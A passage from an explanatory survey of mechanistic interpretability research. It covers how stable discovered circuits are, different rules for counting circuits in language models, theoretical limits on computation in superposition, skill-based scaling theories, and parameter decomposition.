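The brackets mean rounding down. To derive the formula, suppose someone changes *r* examples. With probability *pʳ*, the random deletions remove all of them, and the discovery method runs on the same data as before. The part's share of the votes can therefore fall by at most 1 − *pʳ*. In the experiments on images, *p* was 0.6 and τ was 0.95. One change can lower a share of 0.95 to no less than 0.55, which is still a majority, but two changes could lower it to 0.31, so *r* is 1. The argument guarantees only a majority, not the original 95%, so the safest reading is that the changes can't turn an included part into an excluded one.

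A radius of one example is a modest guarantee. Larger datasets allow higher deletion rates, and Anani and colleagues report radii of up to 59.

The circuits also became smaller. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the original method needed 30% of the edges to reach its best accuracy of 100%, and the certified version needed 12.9%. On the year task, the figures were 4% and 1%. The researchers tuned *p* and τ for each language task and reported the best result, so the circuits may shrink less with settings chosen in advance.

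The results for image classifiers are harder to interpret, though they look more impressive. On a set of difficult photographs, certified circuits reached 94% accuracy and the full model 7%, so the circuits were not reproducing the model's behaviour. Anani and colleagues tested each class's circuit only on images of that class, so a circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would get a perfect score for crocodiles.

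A stable circuit also may not be the only one. If a model contains two identical circuits and the discovery method always picks the first, the certificate will be as strong as possible even though the second circuit exists. The certificate covers only changes to the data under one discovery method, so a different method or kind of ablation could produce another circuit with an equally good certificate.

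### From attention heads to neurons

Most of these findings are about model parts coarser than the neurons in Llama's Dallas circuit. The language-model studies by Miller, Shi, Geng, Anani and their colleagues, and the study of variance, mainly concern attention heads, MLP blocks and the edges between them. The exhaustive search used individual neurons, but its main example had only six hidden neurons. Anani and colleagues also certified individual channels, but in image models, and they leave larger language models to future work.

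The choice of ablation should also affect neuron circuits, because a neuron's average activation can be far from zero. Sampling probably affects them too. Méloux and colleagues did not test RelP, the method used to find the neuron circuits, but they name it among the methods that also have to average varying scores over a limited set of prompts and then apply a cut-off. With thousands of neurons close to the cut-off, small changes in the scores could add or remove many of them. A stable result for heads in GPT-2 small doesn't show how often this happens with neurons, so it would have to be measured.

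In the grammar experiment by Arora and colleagues, the neuron circuit had nearly perfect completeness as well as faithfulness, which makes a second, entirely separate circuit unlikely. There could still be other circuits that share the most important neurons and differ in the rest.

In the Dallas circuit, these doubts apply mainly to the exact list of 257 neurons, which depends on a cut-off and one prompt. They apply less to the role of the "Texas" group, because interventions support it.

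Certification might not help with the Texas step. Suppose someone applied it to the 50 capital questions with the settings used for images, and only the Dallas question was about Texas. Each run would have a 60% chance of deleting that question, so a neuron that entered the circuit only because of Dallas would appear in at most 40% of runs. The procedure would abstain on that neuron, however important it was to the Dallas answer. A "say a capital" neuron that mattered for most of the questions would have a much better chance of being certified.

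## Where one circuit ends and another begins

Treating the 50 capital questions as one dataset assumes that the model uses a single circuit to answer all of them. One could equally say that each question has its own circuit, since tracing produces a separate graph for each. The first description gives one circuit and the second gives 50, so counting a model's circuits requires a rule for what counts as a single circuit.

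### Four rules

One way to separate circuits is to give every prompt its own, which we can call the prompt rule. An attribution graph is a circuit under this rule because it contains only parts that were active on one input.

Under the task rule, all the prompts for a task share a circuit. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) describes researchers as defining a task by choosing a distribution of prompts, a rule for the correct answers and a measure of success. The number of tasks therefore depends on the researcher as well as the model. Naming state capitals could be one task or a small part of a broader task, such as answering geography questions.

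Under the mechanism rule, a circuit is a set of weights that does one job on many inputs. If the same neurons push the answer towards a capital city in every question, they form one circuit.

Under the pattern rule, a circuit is a way of connecting parts, whatever the parts represent. The Dallas and Oakland graphs in Haiku have the same layout, so they count as two instances of one circuit.

Suppose a researcher writes 50 questions, each about the capital of a different state. The prompt rule gives 50 circuits, or 100 if each question is worded two ways. The task rule and the pattern rule both give one. The mechanism rule gives 51 parts, one to represent each state and one, shared by all the questions, to produce a capital. The evidence for the shared part is fairly good, because steering a single "say a capital" neuron in Llama changed the answer from the capital to the state for most of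 the 50 questions.

The rules diverge further when the questions also cover currencies. To name the currency of the country containing Lyon, a model could go from Lyon to France, then from France to the euro. Suppose there are *n* countries and *k* facts about each one, such as its capital, currency and main language.

| Rule | Number of circuits | 200 countries, 2 facts each | 200 countries, 10 facts each |
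|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | *n* × *k* | 400 | 2,000 |
| Task | *k* | 2 | 10 |
| Mechanism | *n* + *k* | 202 | 210 |
| Pattern | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The figure for the mechanism rule assumes that the model adds a cue for the country to a cue for the kind of answer. If "France" and "currency" together trigger a lookup of "euro" instead, each stored fact might be a separate mechanism, and there could be 2,000 of them. The Dallas experiments don't distinguish between these two possibilities, so we can't tell from them which figure is closer.

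It is also unclear whether the model uses the same mechanism to find state capitals and country capitals. Lindsey and colleagues needed stronger injections for some places other than U.S. states, which might mean that the two mechanisms are partly different, but there are other possible explanations.

### The Dallas question in French

The question "Quelle est la capitale de l'État où se trouve Dallas ?" has the same answer as the English version. The two questions have separate circuits under the prompt rule and the same circuit under the pattern rule. Under the task rule, they have the same circuit only if the researcher includes French prompts in the task.

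Under the mechanism rule, whether English and French prompts use the same circuit depends on how many parts work in both languages. The neurons in Llama's Dallas circuit suggest a mixture. The "state" and "capital" groups each include a neuron for the English word only and, a layer or two later, one for the word in several languages. We therefore expect a French prompt to use different neurons to read the words, then many of the same neurons a few layers later. This prediction comes from the neurons' descriptions, not from tracing a French prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also list multilingual structure among the mechanisms their method found in Haiku, so sharing between languages is probably not unique to Llama.

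If that prediction is right, the mechanisms for the English and French questions have separate beginnings and a common middle, so they are neither one circuit nor two. Anyone counting circuits has to either split them into smaller mechanisms or decide how much they must share to count as one circuit.

### Sharing within a task and between tasks

The task rule is most useful if prompts for the same task rely on mostly the same parts and different tasks rely on different ones. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested both conditions on six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions, completing a sentence with the right name, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and answering easy and hard science exam questions. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

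One study used 1,000 prompts per task and, for each prompt, kept the 10% of parts with the highest attribution. It defined the task's circuit as the parts kept for at least half of the prompts. It did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts, and once with neurons.

In the table below, "recurrence" is the share of a typical prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. "Specificity gap" is the drop in accuracy on a task when the researchers ablate its own circuit, minus the average drop when they ablate the other five tasks' circuits.

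| Parts | Attribution method | Recurrence | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

When circuits are made of attention heads and MLP blocks, most parts recur from prompt to prompt. For most tasks, ablating these parts did more harm than ablating a random set of similar parts. But when integrated gradients was used to find the circuits, ablating another task's circuit did about as much harm as ablating the task's own. These circuits would have passed the usual tests, and a researcher who had studied only addition might well have called one of them "the addition circuit".

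The size of the parts explains much of this result. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and the circuit that integrated gradients found for a typical prompt contained 20 to 24 of them. Removing that many blocks would presumably ruin almost any task, even if every task used different neurons inside them. Too few blocks are left outside the circuit to form a random set with the same mix of parts, so the comparison with random sets is also hard to interpret for this model. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 parts belonged to all six circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, which suggests a general-purpose role.

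The results for neurons were nearly the opposite. Accuracy on a task fell far more when the researchers ablated that task's neurons than when they ablated another task's, but only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for one prompt belonged to the task's circuit. The 10% cut-off was generous, because it kept more than 22,000 neurons in these models, while the Dallas circuit in Llama 3.1 8B has 257. Many of the 22,000 probably contributed little and passed the cut-off on some prompts but not others. Recurrence was also low with a 1% cut-off, but that still keeps more than 2,000 neurons, so a much smaller circuit might be more consistent across prompts.

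Li and Subramani repeated the experiment in Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders. Average recurrence was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model, and the specificity gap was about the same. Most of the increase came from the addition task, where recurrence rose from 4% to 41%. Learned features therefore didn't produce circuits that were both consistent and specific, at least in this model.

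A circuit for a whole task can leave out features that matter for individual prompts. In the name task, ablating the 256 features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating the top 10% of features for each individual prompt made the correct name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. For the same reason, a single circuit for the fifty capitals might contain "say a capital" but no states.

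The attribution method affected the circuits more than the task did. When the parts were attention heads and MLP blocks, circuits found with integrated gradients for two different tasks had an average overlap (parts in both circuits divided by parts in either) of 0.56. Two circuits found for the same task, one with integrated gradients and the other with RelP, had an overlap of only 0.23. If low overlap were enough to make two circuits different, switching methods would seem to change the circuit more than switching from addition to science questions.

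### Groups of related tasks

In larger models, and with a much stricter cut-off, related tasks share some neurons. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They sorted the tasks into language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, following a division from research on the human brain. For each task, they compared pairs of similar prompts with different answers and kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attribution.

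The average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. The researchers then replaced the activations of one task's neurons with those from the alternative prompt and measured the effect on every other task. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The contrast was clearest for language, where replacing one task's activations lowered accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks but by less than 0.5% on tasks in other domains. For social reasoning, the figures were 7.9% and 2.0%.

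When Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by overlap alone, they largely recovered the four domains. But even within a domain, most of the top neurons for one task were not among the top neurons for another. The results therefore fit equally well with four circuits or with 46 circuits that share some parts. Comparing paired prompts probably makes the circuits look more separate, because it leaves out neurons that contribute equally to every prompt.

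A researcher could also remove the shared neurons. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) takes the top 0.5% of neurons for each of seven tasks and discards those that appear in all seven lists. In four of the models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, ablating the remaining neurons for one task lowered accuracy on that task but hardly affected the others. This is a practical way to separate general neurons from more specialized ones, but which neurons count as general depends on which tasks the researcher includes. If all seven tasks were in English, a neuron for reading English would appear in every list. It might not appear in the list for an eighth task in French, and then it would no longer count as general.

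### Shared parts with different jobs

Earlier research often took shared parts as evidence of a shared method. Li and Subramani cite a finding that the circuit for completing names in GPT-2 Medium shares 78% of its attention heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. They point out that every task could need the shared heads.

A shared part can also do different things in different tasks. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models the same three facts about a small network of points (whether there is an arrow from A to B, from B to C and from A to C) with one of two instructions. One instruction asked whether A leads to C by way of B, and the other asked whether there is a direct arrow from A to C. They then changed the output of an early attention head by a fixed amount and measured the response of later heads. In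 the smallest model, Falcon-H1-1.5B, the effect of one head on another more than doubled when the instruction changed, from 0.0107 to 0.0238 on their scale.

They also edited an early internal state in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B so that the models answered about the second fact, although the written instruction was about the first. The same later heads then responded more to different facts. To see how much the connection between two heads had changed, they tried to predict a later head's response from the change in an earlier one. Using the relationship measured in the current condition, instead of an average over both conditions, reduced the squared error by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen.

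At least in Gemma, the result is a problem for any rule that identifies a circuit by a list of heads, because the two conditions involve the same heads and weights but the influence between the heads differs. Under the mechanism rule, these heads could be described as belonging to two circuits or as doing a single, more general job, such as passing on whichever fact the instruction specifies. Analyzing neurons or features instead of whole heads might show which description is better, because a head can carry several kinds of information at once.

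### How similar two circuits have to be

Instead of deciding which parts belong to a circuit, Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, gives every edge a number and compares the numbers. For a task or subtask *s*, the score of an edge *e* is the average change in a performance measure *L* when the researcher ablates that edge:

*c*ₛ(*e*) = average of [*L*(model without *e*) − *L*(model)]

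Sun calls this set of scores a soft circuit. To compare two soft circuits, he ranks the edges in each by score and computes the correlation between the rankings. The circuits are α-equivalent if the correlation is at least α.

He applied this to addition in Gemma 2 2B, with 64 subtasks, one for each pair of operand lengths from one to eight digits. At a threshold of 0.4, all the subtasks fell into one family. At 0.6, they formed about five families, grouped mostly by which operand was longer and by how much. As the threshold approached 1, every subtask became its own family. The model therefore has one, about five or 64 addition circuits, depending on the threshold.

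Some thresholds may still be more informative than others. The families at 0.6 seem to reflect a real difference in the model's behaviour, because reversing the lengths of the two operands sometimes changed its accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. A general method for addition would work equally well in either order. But 80% of the families appeared between thresholds of 0.58 and 0.79, so the number of families at 0.6 is sensitive to small changes in the threshold.

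Despite its name, α-equivalence doesn't always divide circuits into clear groups. At a threshold of 0.6, circuit A could match B and B could match C, each with a correlation of 0.65, while A and C have a correlation of only 0.4 and don't match. Putting all three in one family requires a further decision to allow such chains. The correlation also weights the ranks of all 79,000 or so edges equally, though most of them probably matter little for addition.

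Sun mainly studies what he calls circuit stability, the average similarity between the circuits for two randomly chosen subtasks. If there are several reasonable ways to divide a task into subtasks, he takes the lowest average. He argues that a model with a general method should have a stable circuit wherever that method applies. For example, adding parentheses to a logical expression that contains only "not" doesn't change its value, so the circuit should stay the same. In phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, the parentheses changed the circuit and lowered accuracy by 40%. A change in the circuit was appropriate when the expression also contained "and", because parentheses can then change the order of evaluation.

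Sun also found that asking two larger models to reason step by step made their circuits more stable on questions about sports. These few case studies show only a correlation between stability and accuracy. They do suggest that some differences between circuits matter for how well a model generalises, which is a reason to count such circuits separately. But Sun acknowledges that two different circuits can carry out the same procedure, and his measure would still count them as different.

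### Connections that hold for every prompt

The mechanism rule is probably closest to what most people mean when they ask how many circuits a model has. To apply it, a researcher needs to know which connections hold across inputs, and an attribution graph doesn't show this directly. Each edge is the source node's activation multiplied by a weight that depends partly on the attention pattern, which changes with the prompt.

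Ameisen and colleagues separate out the part of the connection that stays the same. If *d*(*s*, ℓ) is the fixed direction that a source feature *s* writes to the residual stream at layer ℓ, and *e*(*t*) is the fixed direction that a later feature *t* reads, their "virtual weight" is:

*V*(*s*, *t*) = [Σ_ℓ *d*(*s*, ℓ)] · *e*(*t*)

The sum covers the layers from the source feature's layer up to the one before the target's. Suppose the virtual weight between two features is 0.6. If the source has an activation of 4 on a prompt, it contributes 2.4 to the target's input through the residual stream, ignoring normalisation. The weight is still 0.6 on prompts where the source is inactive and contributes nothing.

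Interference makes it difficult to identify a model's circuits by computing all the virtual weights and keeping the large ones, without running any prompts. Because the features' directions overlap, nearly every pair of features has some connection by accident.

A rough calculation shows how many connections between features could be accidental. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. But with 30 million features, one feature would have about 40,000 accidental cosines above 0.05 in size, and the largest would be near 0.09. A real connection of 0.05 would be very hard to pick out. Most of the accidental connections are harmless, because the features are never active on the same text. Real features don't point in random directions, so the actual numbers will differ, but Ameisen and colleagues saw the same kind of problem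 in their 18-layer model. Many of the largest virtual weights of a feature for saying the name of a game connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

They reduced the interference by taking into account how often features are active together. If *a*ₛ and *a*ₜ are the activations of the source and target, the corrected weight is:

*V*(*s*, *t*) × average(*a*ₛ*a*ₜ) / average(*a*ₜ)

The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted by how active the target is. Multiplying by this average reduces an accidental weight of 0.09 to zero if the two features never occur together. It raises a weight of 0.05 to 0.2 if the average is 4. With this correction, many more of the game feature's strongest connections made sense.

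However, the corrected weights depend on the text used to compute the averages as well as on the model's own weights. Ameisen and colleagues found that some extremely small virtual weights became strong connections after the correction. The correction also handles inhibition badly. If a feature for a familiar name reliably suppresses a "can't answer" feature, the two will rarely be active together, so the corrected weight will be close to zero even though the connection matters.

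Virtual weights also leave out connections that run through attention. These include a central link in the circuit, which carries information about Texas from the word "Dallas" to the end of the prompt.

Addition is the clearest success for this approach. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 through Haiku and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. This removed much of the interference, and most of the remaining connections were interpretable. For example, features for saying a number that ends in 5 received input from features for adding 6 and 9 and from features for adding 7 and 8. The graph for a single sum, 36 + 59, was one case of a more general circuit. Most other tasks have many more possible prompts, so researchers usually can't check a circuit on all of them.

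A mechanism may also be hard to recognise across prompts, because a dictionary can divide it among many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also tended to become less general as the dictionary grew. A researcher could therefore count one circuit or several for saying "during", and a larger dictionary might raise the count even if the model stayed the same.

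## How many circuits a large model contains

There is no accepted count of the circuits in any large language model. The number depends partly on what counts as one circuit. Even if one counts only mechanisms, meaning sets of weights that do one job across many prompts, the evidence is indirect. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, rough calculations give between a few hundred and several million circuits, depending on the assumptions.

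### Dividing up the neurons

Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons (32 layers of 14,336), and its circuit for the Dallas question contains 257 of them. If every circuit were that size and no two shared a neuron, the model would have room for only 1,785 circuits. Covering ten facts about each of 200 countries, with a separate circuit for each fact, would take 2,000.

However, circuits do share neurons, including the 12 that Arora and colleagues found in the circuits for every dataset, and even a little sharing raises the limit greatly. Suppose two circuits can share at most one neuron, so that each pair of neurons belongs to at most one circuit. The model has about 105 billion pairs of neurons, and a circuit of 257 neurons contains 32,896 pairs, so the limit rises to about 3.2 million circuits. If circuits can share any number of neurons, the limit is the number of possible sets of 257 neurons,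 which has more than 900 digits. Almost none of these sets would compute anything useful, so we can infer very little about the number of circuits from the number of neurons alone. A better limit has to account for interference between circuits that share neurons.

### How many computations fit in one network

Interference restricts computation much more than storage. The number of nearly perpendicular directions available for storing features grows exponentially with a layer's width. But when the network computes with those features over several steps, the errors at each step have to be small enough for the next step to work.

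*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple case in which a layer receives *m* features, each either on or off, and must compute for every pair whether both are on. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, since ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) is 1 if features *a* and *b* are both on and 0 otherwise. For 1,000 features, this takes 499,500 neurons.

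Their method connects each neuron to a random selection of features, and the neuron fires when at least two of them are on. To check whether "Texas" and "capital" are both on, the method averages the outputs of the neurons connected to both. If both features are on, all these neurons fire and the average is 1. If "Texas" and "river" are on, a neuron in this group fires only if it also happens to be connected to "river". If 3 out of 40 are, the average is 0.075, which is close enough to zero. The method works only when few features are on at once, because otherwise too many neurons fire by accident.

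The researchers show that this takes roughly *m*^(2/3) neurons, even if the features overlap. For 1,000 features that would be 100 neurons, but the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. In their proof for the simplest case, these include the eighth power of log *m*, which is about 5 million when *m* is 1,000, so the theorem guarantees no saving at that size. They also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already contains approximate answers for all the pairs, so training would not have to build the arrangement from scratch.

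Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, whatever the method, a network whose parameters take up *B* bits can compute at most 2^*B* different functions, because the parameters have at most 2^*B* possible settings. There are 1,000! ways to reorder 1,000 features, so a network that could carry out any of them, given the right settings, would need at least log₂(1,000!) bits, or about 8,530.

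For the problems they study, *n* neurons can therefore compute at most on the order of *n*²/log *n* features. They also give a construction that comes close to this limit, and conclude that a network's number of parameters is a good estimator of the number of features it computes. If we ignore the unknown constant, a layer with 14,336 neurons could compute about 15 million features.

This limit applies to networks that must be able to compute any function in a large class. A particular set of computations may have a much shorter description. For example, reversing the order of 1,000 features takes one short instruction rather than 8,530 bits. Facts such as the capitals of countries have little regularity of this kind, so the limit is probably more relevant to them than to grammar or arithmetic.

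### A worked example

A circuit usually does more than check whether two features are on. So in *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) asked how many small networks, each doing a separate task, could fit inside a large one. They concluded that the limit depends on the small networks' total number of parameters, not their number of neurons. Some of their mathematics was wrong because errors build up from layer to layer. *Circuits in Superposition 2* corrects it and reaches much the same conclusion.

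Suppose the large network has *D* neurons per layer, each small circuit has *d*, and *z* circuits are active at a time. Apart from logarithmic factors, the largest number of circuits is:

*T*ₘₐₓ ≈ *D*² / (*z*² *d*²)

The Dallas circuit has 257 neurons in a 32-layer model, or about 8 per layer. With *D* = 14,336 and *d* = 8, the ratio *D*/*d* is 1,792, which is the number of circuits that would fit if they shared no neurons. If 10 circuits are active at once, sharing raises the limit to 1,792²/10², or about 32,000 circuits, which is 18 times as many. If 100 are active, the limit with sharing is only about 320, fewer than would fit without it. Sharing allows more circuits only if fewer than about 42 are active at once, and nobody knows how many are active in Llama.

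The formula comes from an estimate of noise. Active circuits leak a little of their signal into inactive ones that share their neurons. In the next layer, some of this leaked signal returns to the active circuits. Each inactive circuit returns very little, but there are a great many of them. By layer *l*, the typical error in an active circuit is about:

√((*l* − 1) *z* *T* *d*² / *D*²)

With 32,000 circuits, 10 of them active, and a signal of about 1, the error would be 0.32 in layer 2 and 1.8 in layer 32, so the noise would be larger than the signal by the last layer. The construction only suppresses noise in inactive circuits, so 32,000 is too many for a model as deep as Llama unless the active circuits also have some way to remove noise.

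*Rotations in Superposition* tests the idea in a network with weights set by hand to perform many different rotations of two-dimensional inputs. According to a comment on the post, the framework works when *T*(*d*/*D*)² is below 0.004, which leaves little room for superposition in networks small enough for a laptop. At that threshold, more circuits fit with sharing than without it only if the large network is over 250 times as wide as each circuit. If the same threshold held for a network 1,792 times as wide as each circuit, about 12,800 circuits would fit.

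These calculations show how many circuits a network could contain, and a trained model might contain far fewer. The constructions assume that the circuits are unrelated, and *Compressed Computation* (2025) adds that the constructions generally rely on sparse weights, which ordinary language models don't have. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main job, real models also use much less superposition than the theory allows.

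The limits also apply only to mechanisms, not to combinations of them. If a model had 1,000 mechanisms and used 10 of them on each prompt, it could combine them in about 2.6 × 10²³ ways. A network's capacity therefore puts no useful limit on the number of circuits if every attribution graph counts as a separate circuit.

### How the number might grow with model size

As language models get larger, their average loss falls smoothly along a power law, while particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly. To explain this, Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) that models learn indivisible pieces, or "quanta", such as a fact or a simple algorithm. In their model, each piece is either learned or not, and the loss looks smooth because it averages over many small jumps.

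They also assume that some of these skills are useful much more often than others, and that models learn the most useful first. If we number the skills from the most to the least common, the probability that a random prediction needs skill *k* is:

*p*ₖ = *k*^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here α is a positive constant, and dividing by ζ(α+1), the sum of *k*^−(α+1) over all *k*, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that a prediction has a loss of *b* if the model lacks the skill it needs and a lower loss of *a* if the model has it. A model that has learned the first *n* skills then has an average loss of:

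*L*ₙ = *a* + (*b* − *a*) Σₖ₍ₖ₎﹥ₙ *p*ₖ ≈ *a* + (*b* − *a*) *n*^−α / (α ζ(α+1))

where the sum runs over the skills it has not learned. Finally, suppose every skill takes up *C* parameters. A model with *N* parameters has room for *N*/*C* skills, so the number of skills grows in proportion to the model's size, and the part of the loss that more skills could remove falls as *N*^−α. This is the power law that researchers observe.

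Training data can also limit how many skills a model learns. If a model needs τ examples to learn a skill, and there are *E* examples in total, it will learn every skill for which *E* × *p*ₖ is at least τ. The number of skills it learns is then proportional to (*E*/τ)^(1/(α+1)).

In the Pythia models, a family of open models of different sizes, Michaud and colleagues measured α as about 0.083. At that value, doubling the data would give a model about 90% more skills, slightly fewer than it would gain from doubling its parameters if size were the bottleneck. Because α is so small, a model would need about 4,200 times as many skills to halve the removable part of its loss. If the theory is right, large models contain many skills that are each very rarely useful.

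The theory can't yet be used to calculate how many circuits a large model contains, because nobody has measured *C*, the number of parameters a skill takes. An 8-billion-parameter model has room for 8,000 skills if each takes a million parameters, or 8 million if each takes a thousand. Skills probably also differ in size, since remembering one capital should take fewer parameters than adding two numbers.

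### Evidence for and against separate skills

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. In each subtask, a network had to work out whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. Larger networks learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. The networks usually learned each subtask fairly suddenly, but the total loss fell smoothly. This shows that the proposed mechanism can produce a power law, though the researchers had built the separate skills into the data.

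Language models fit this pattern less closely. For some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but more typically it fell at several sizes. The researchers suggest that most predictions draw on several skills, each learned at a different size. They acknowledge that gradual learning might be a simpler explanation.

They also tried to find the skills in the smallest Pythia model. If two predictions use the same part of a model, similar changes to its weights should improve both. They therefore took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted well, calculated the gradient of the loss for each one, and grouped tokens with similar gradients into clusters. Many of the clusters made sense, such as one containing tokens that continued a sequence of numbers.

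If the clusters correspond to skills, their sizes should follow the same power law, with a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This is compatible with the theory, but it is weak evidence because quite different slopes would also have fit. The researchers chose the number of clusters themselves and tried many values, so that number is not a count of skills.

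Later work has made the theory harder to test through scaling curves. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that in a toy model with strong superposition, the loss stays close to a power law whatever the feature frequencies. With weak superposition, the loss follows a power law if the feature frequencies do. A smooth power law is therefore not good evidence that a model has learned separate skills in order of how often they are used. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* tries to combine the skill-based account with one in which a network gradually approximates a smooth function.

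A sudden improvement may not correspond to a single new skill. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes networks that gradually learned useful internal features before they suddenly became able to do the whole task. Someone who looked only at performance might count one skill, although the network had learned several parts beforehand.

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the theory treats skills as independent and leaves out how they build on one another. Michaud and colleagues had already raised the possibility that skills depend on one another. Evidence for such dependencies includes a study, cited by *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), in which language models learned component tasks before the tasks that combined them. If "name the capital of the state containing this city" reuses two simpler skills, counting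 it as a third skill would count much of the same machinery twice.

Dependencies also affect the rate of learning. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares two models. In the first, the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to the skill's frequency. In the second, skills are learned one after another at a steady pace. With Michaud and colleagues' value for α, the first model predicts that loss falls as a power law in training steps with an exponent of 0.077, and the second predicts an exponent of 0.083. These exponents would be very hard to tell apart in a real training run.

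### Taking the weights apart

A more direct approach is to divide a model's weights into mechanisms and count them. In 2025, Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey introduced a way to do this called stochastic parameter decomposition. It writes each weight matrix as a sum:

*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term before Δ is a subcomponent, which responds to one direction in the incoming activations, *v*, and writes in one direction, *u*. Δ contains whatever the subcomponents don't reproduce. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms in superposition.

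For each token, a second network estimates how much the output depends on each subcomponent, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. If the estimate is 0.2, the researchers multiply the subcomponent by a random number between 0.2 and 1 and check that the model's output stays nearly the same. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the estimates together, with a penalty that keeps the estimates as low as possible. Any one token should then need only a few of the subcomponents.

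The random numbers help detect subcomponents whose effects cancel out. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so always removing them together would make it look as if the model uses neither. Removing only one changes the logit by 5.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, made this test stricter and applied it to a whole language model for the first time. They tried random reductions and also searched for the combination of reductions that does the most damage. They added a penalty on how often a token needs each subcomponent, so the method tends to split subcomponents that do several unrelated jobs.

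Their model has four layers and 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, but only 9,972 were still in use at the end of training, and processing a token required 205 of them on average. The figure of 9,972 is more informative than a number of clusters because the researchers did not choose it in advance, but it still depends on how heavily they weighted the penalties and on their cut-off for counting a subcomponent as in use.

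The decomposition is also far from exact. With all its subcomponents active, the decomposed model had a loss of 2.72, against 2.71 for the original. With only those the method identified as necessary for each token, the loss rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, about what the original model had after 8–12% of its training. When the researchers spent 160 steps searching for the most damaging reductions to the subcomponents, the resulting predictions were almost unrelated to the original ones. They argue that a good decomposition need not withstand every such reduction, but these results suggest that this one missed or wrongly divided some of the model's mechanisms.

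A subcomponent is a piece of a single weight matrix, and a circuit normally needs several subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues traced circuits of subcomponents for two behaviours, choosing a possessive pronoun of the right gender and closing brackets. The 9,972 subcomponents could form far fewer than 9,972 circuits if each belongs to only one circuit, or far more if circuits share subcomponents.

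The method covered about 28 million of the model's parameters, so it found one subcomponent in use for every 2,800 parameters. At the same rate, a model with 8 billion parameters would have nearly 3 million subcomponents in use. This is only a rough guess because it relies on a single small model, and the rate varied even within that model. Its four layers are the same size, but the number of subcomponents in use ranged from 848 to 3,709 per layer.

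### Models trained to have fewer connections

Researchers can train a model that is easier to take apart instead of decomposing an ordinary one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are zero. For a set of simple tasks, they removed as much of each model as they could without losing the behaviour. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. Ablating one of these circuits while leaving the rest of the network intact made the model much worse at the task.

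This result is a problem for any estimate that divides a model's size by the size of a typical circuit. Two models can be about equally good at predicting text while one needs far larger circuits for the same tasks. The 257 neurons in Llama's Dallas circuit may therefore reflect how developers trained Llama as much as how complicated the question is. The circuits in a sparse model also may not match those in an ordinary, dense model. Gao and colleagues have tried to connect the two kinds of model by training a sparse model together with an existing dense one and learning linear maps between their activations.

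Circuits can overlap even when most weights are zero. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have an understandable role on their own, a far higher fraction than in a dense model. But it also notes that the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. Identifying the interpretable weights is therefore not enough to identify the circuits.

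### Why rare circuits are easy to miss

The other option is to trace many prompts and count the different circuits that turn up. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight into about a quarter of their prompts, but they chose those prompts themselves, so this doesn't mean they found a quarter of Haiku's circuits.

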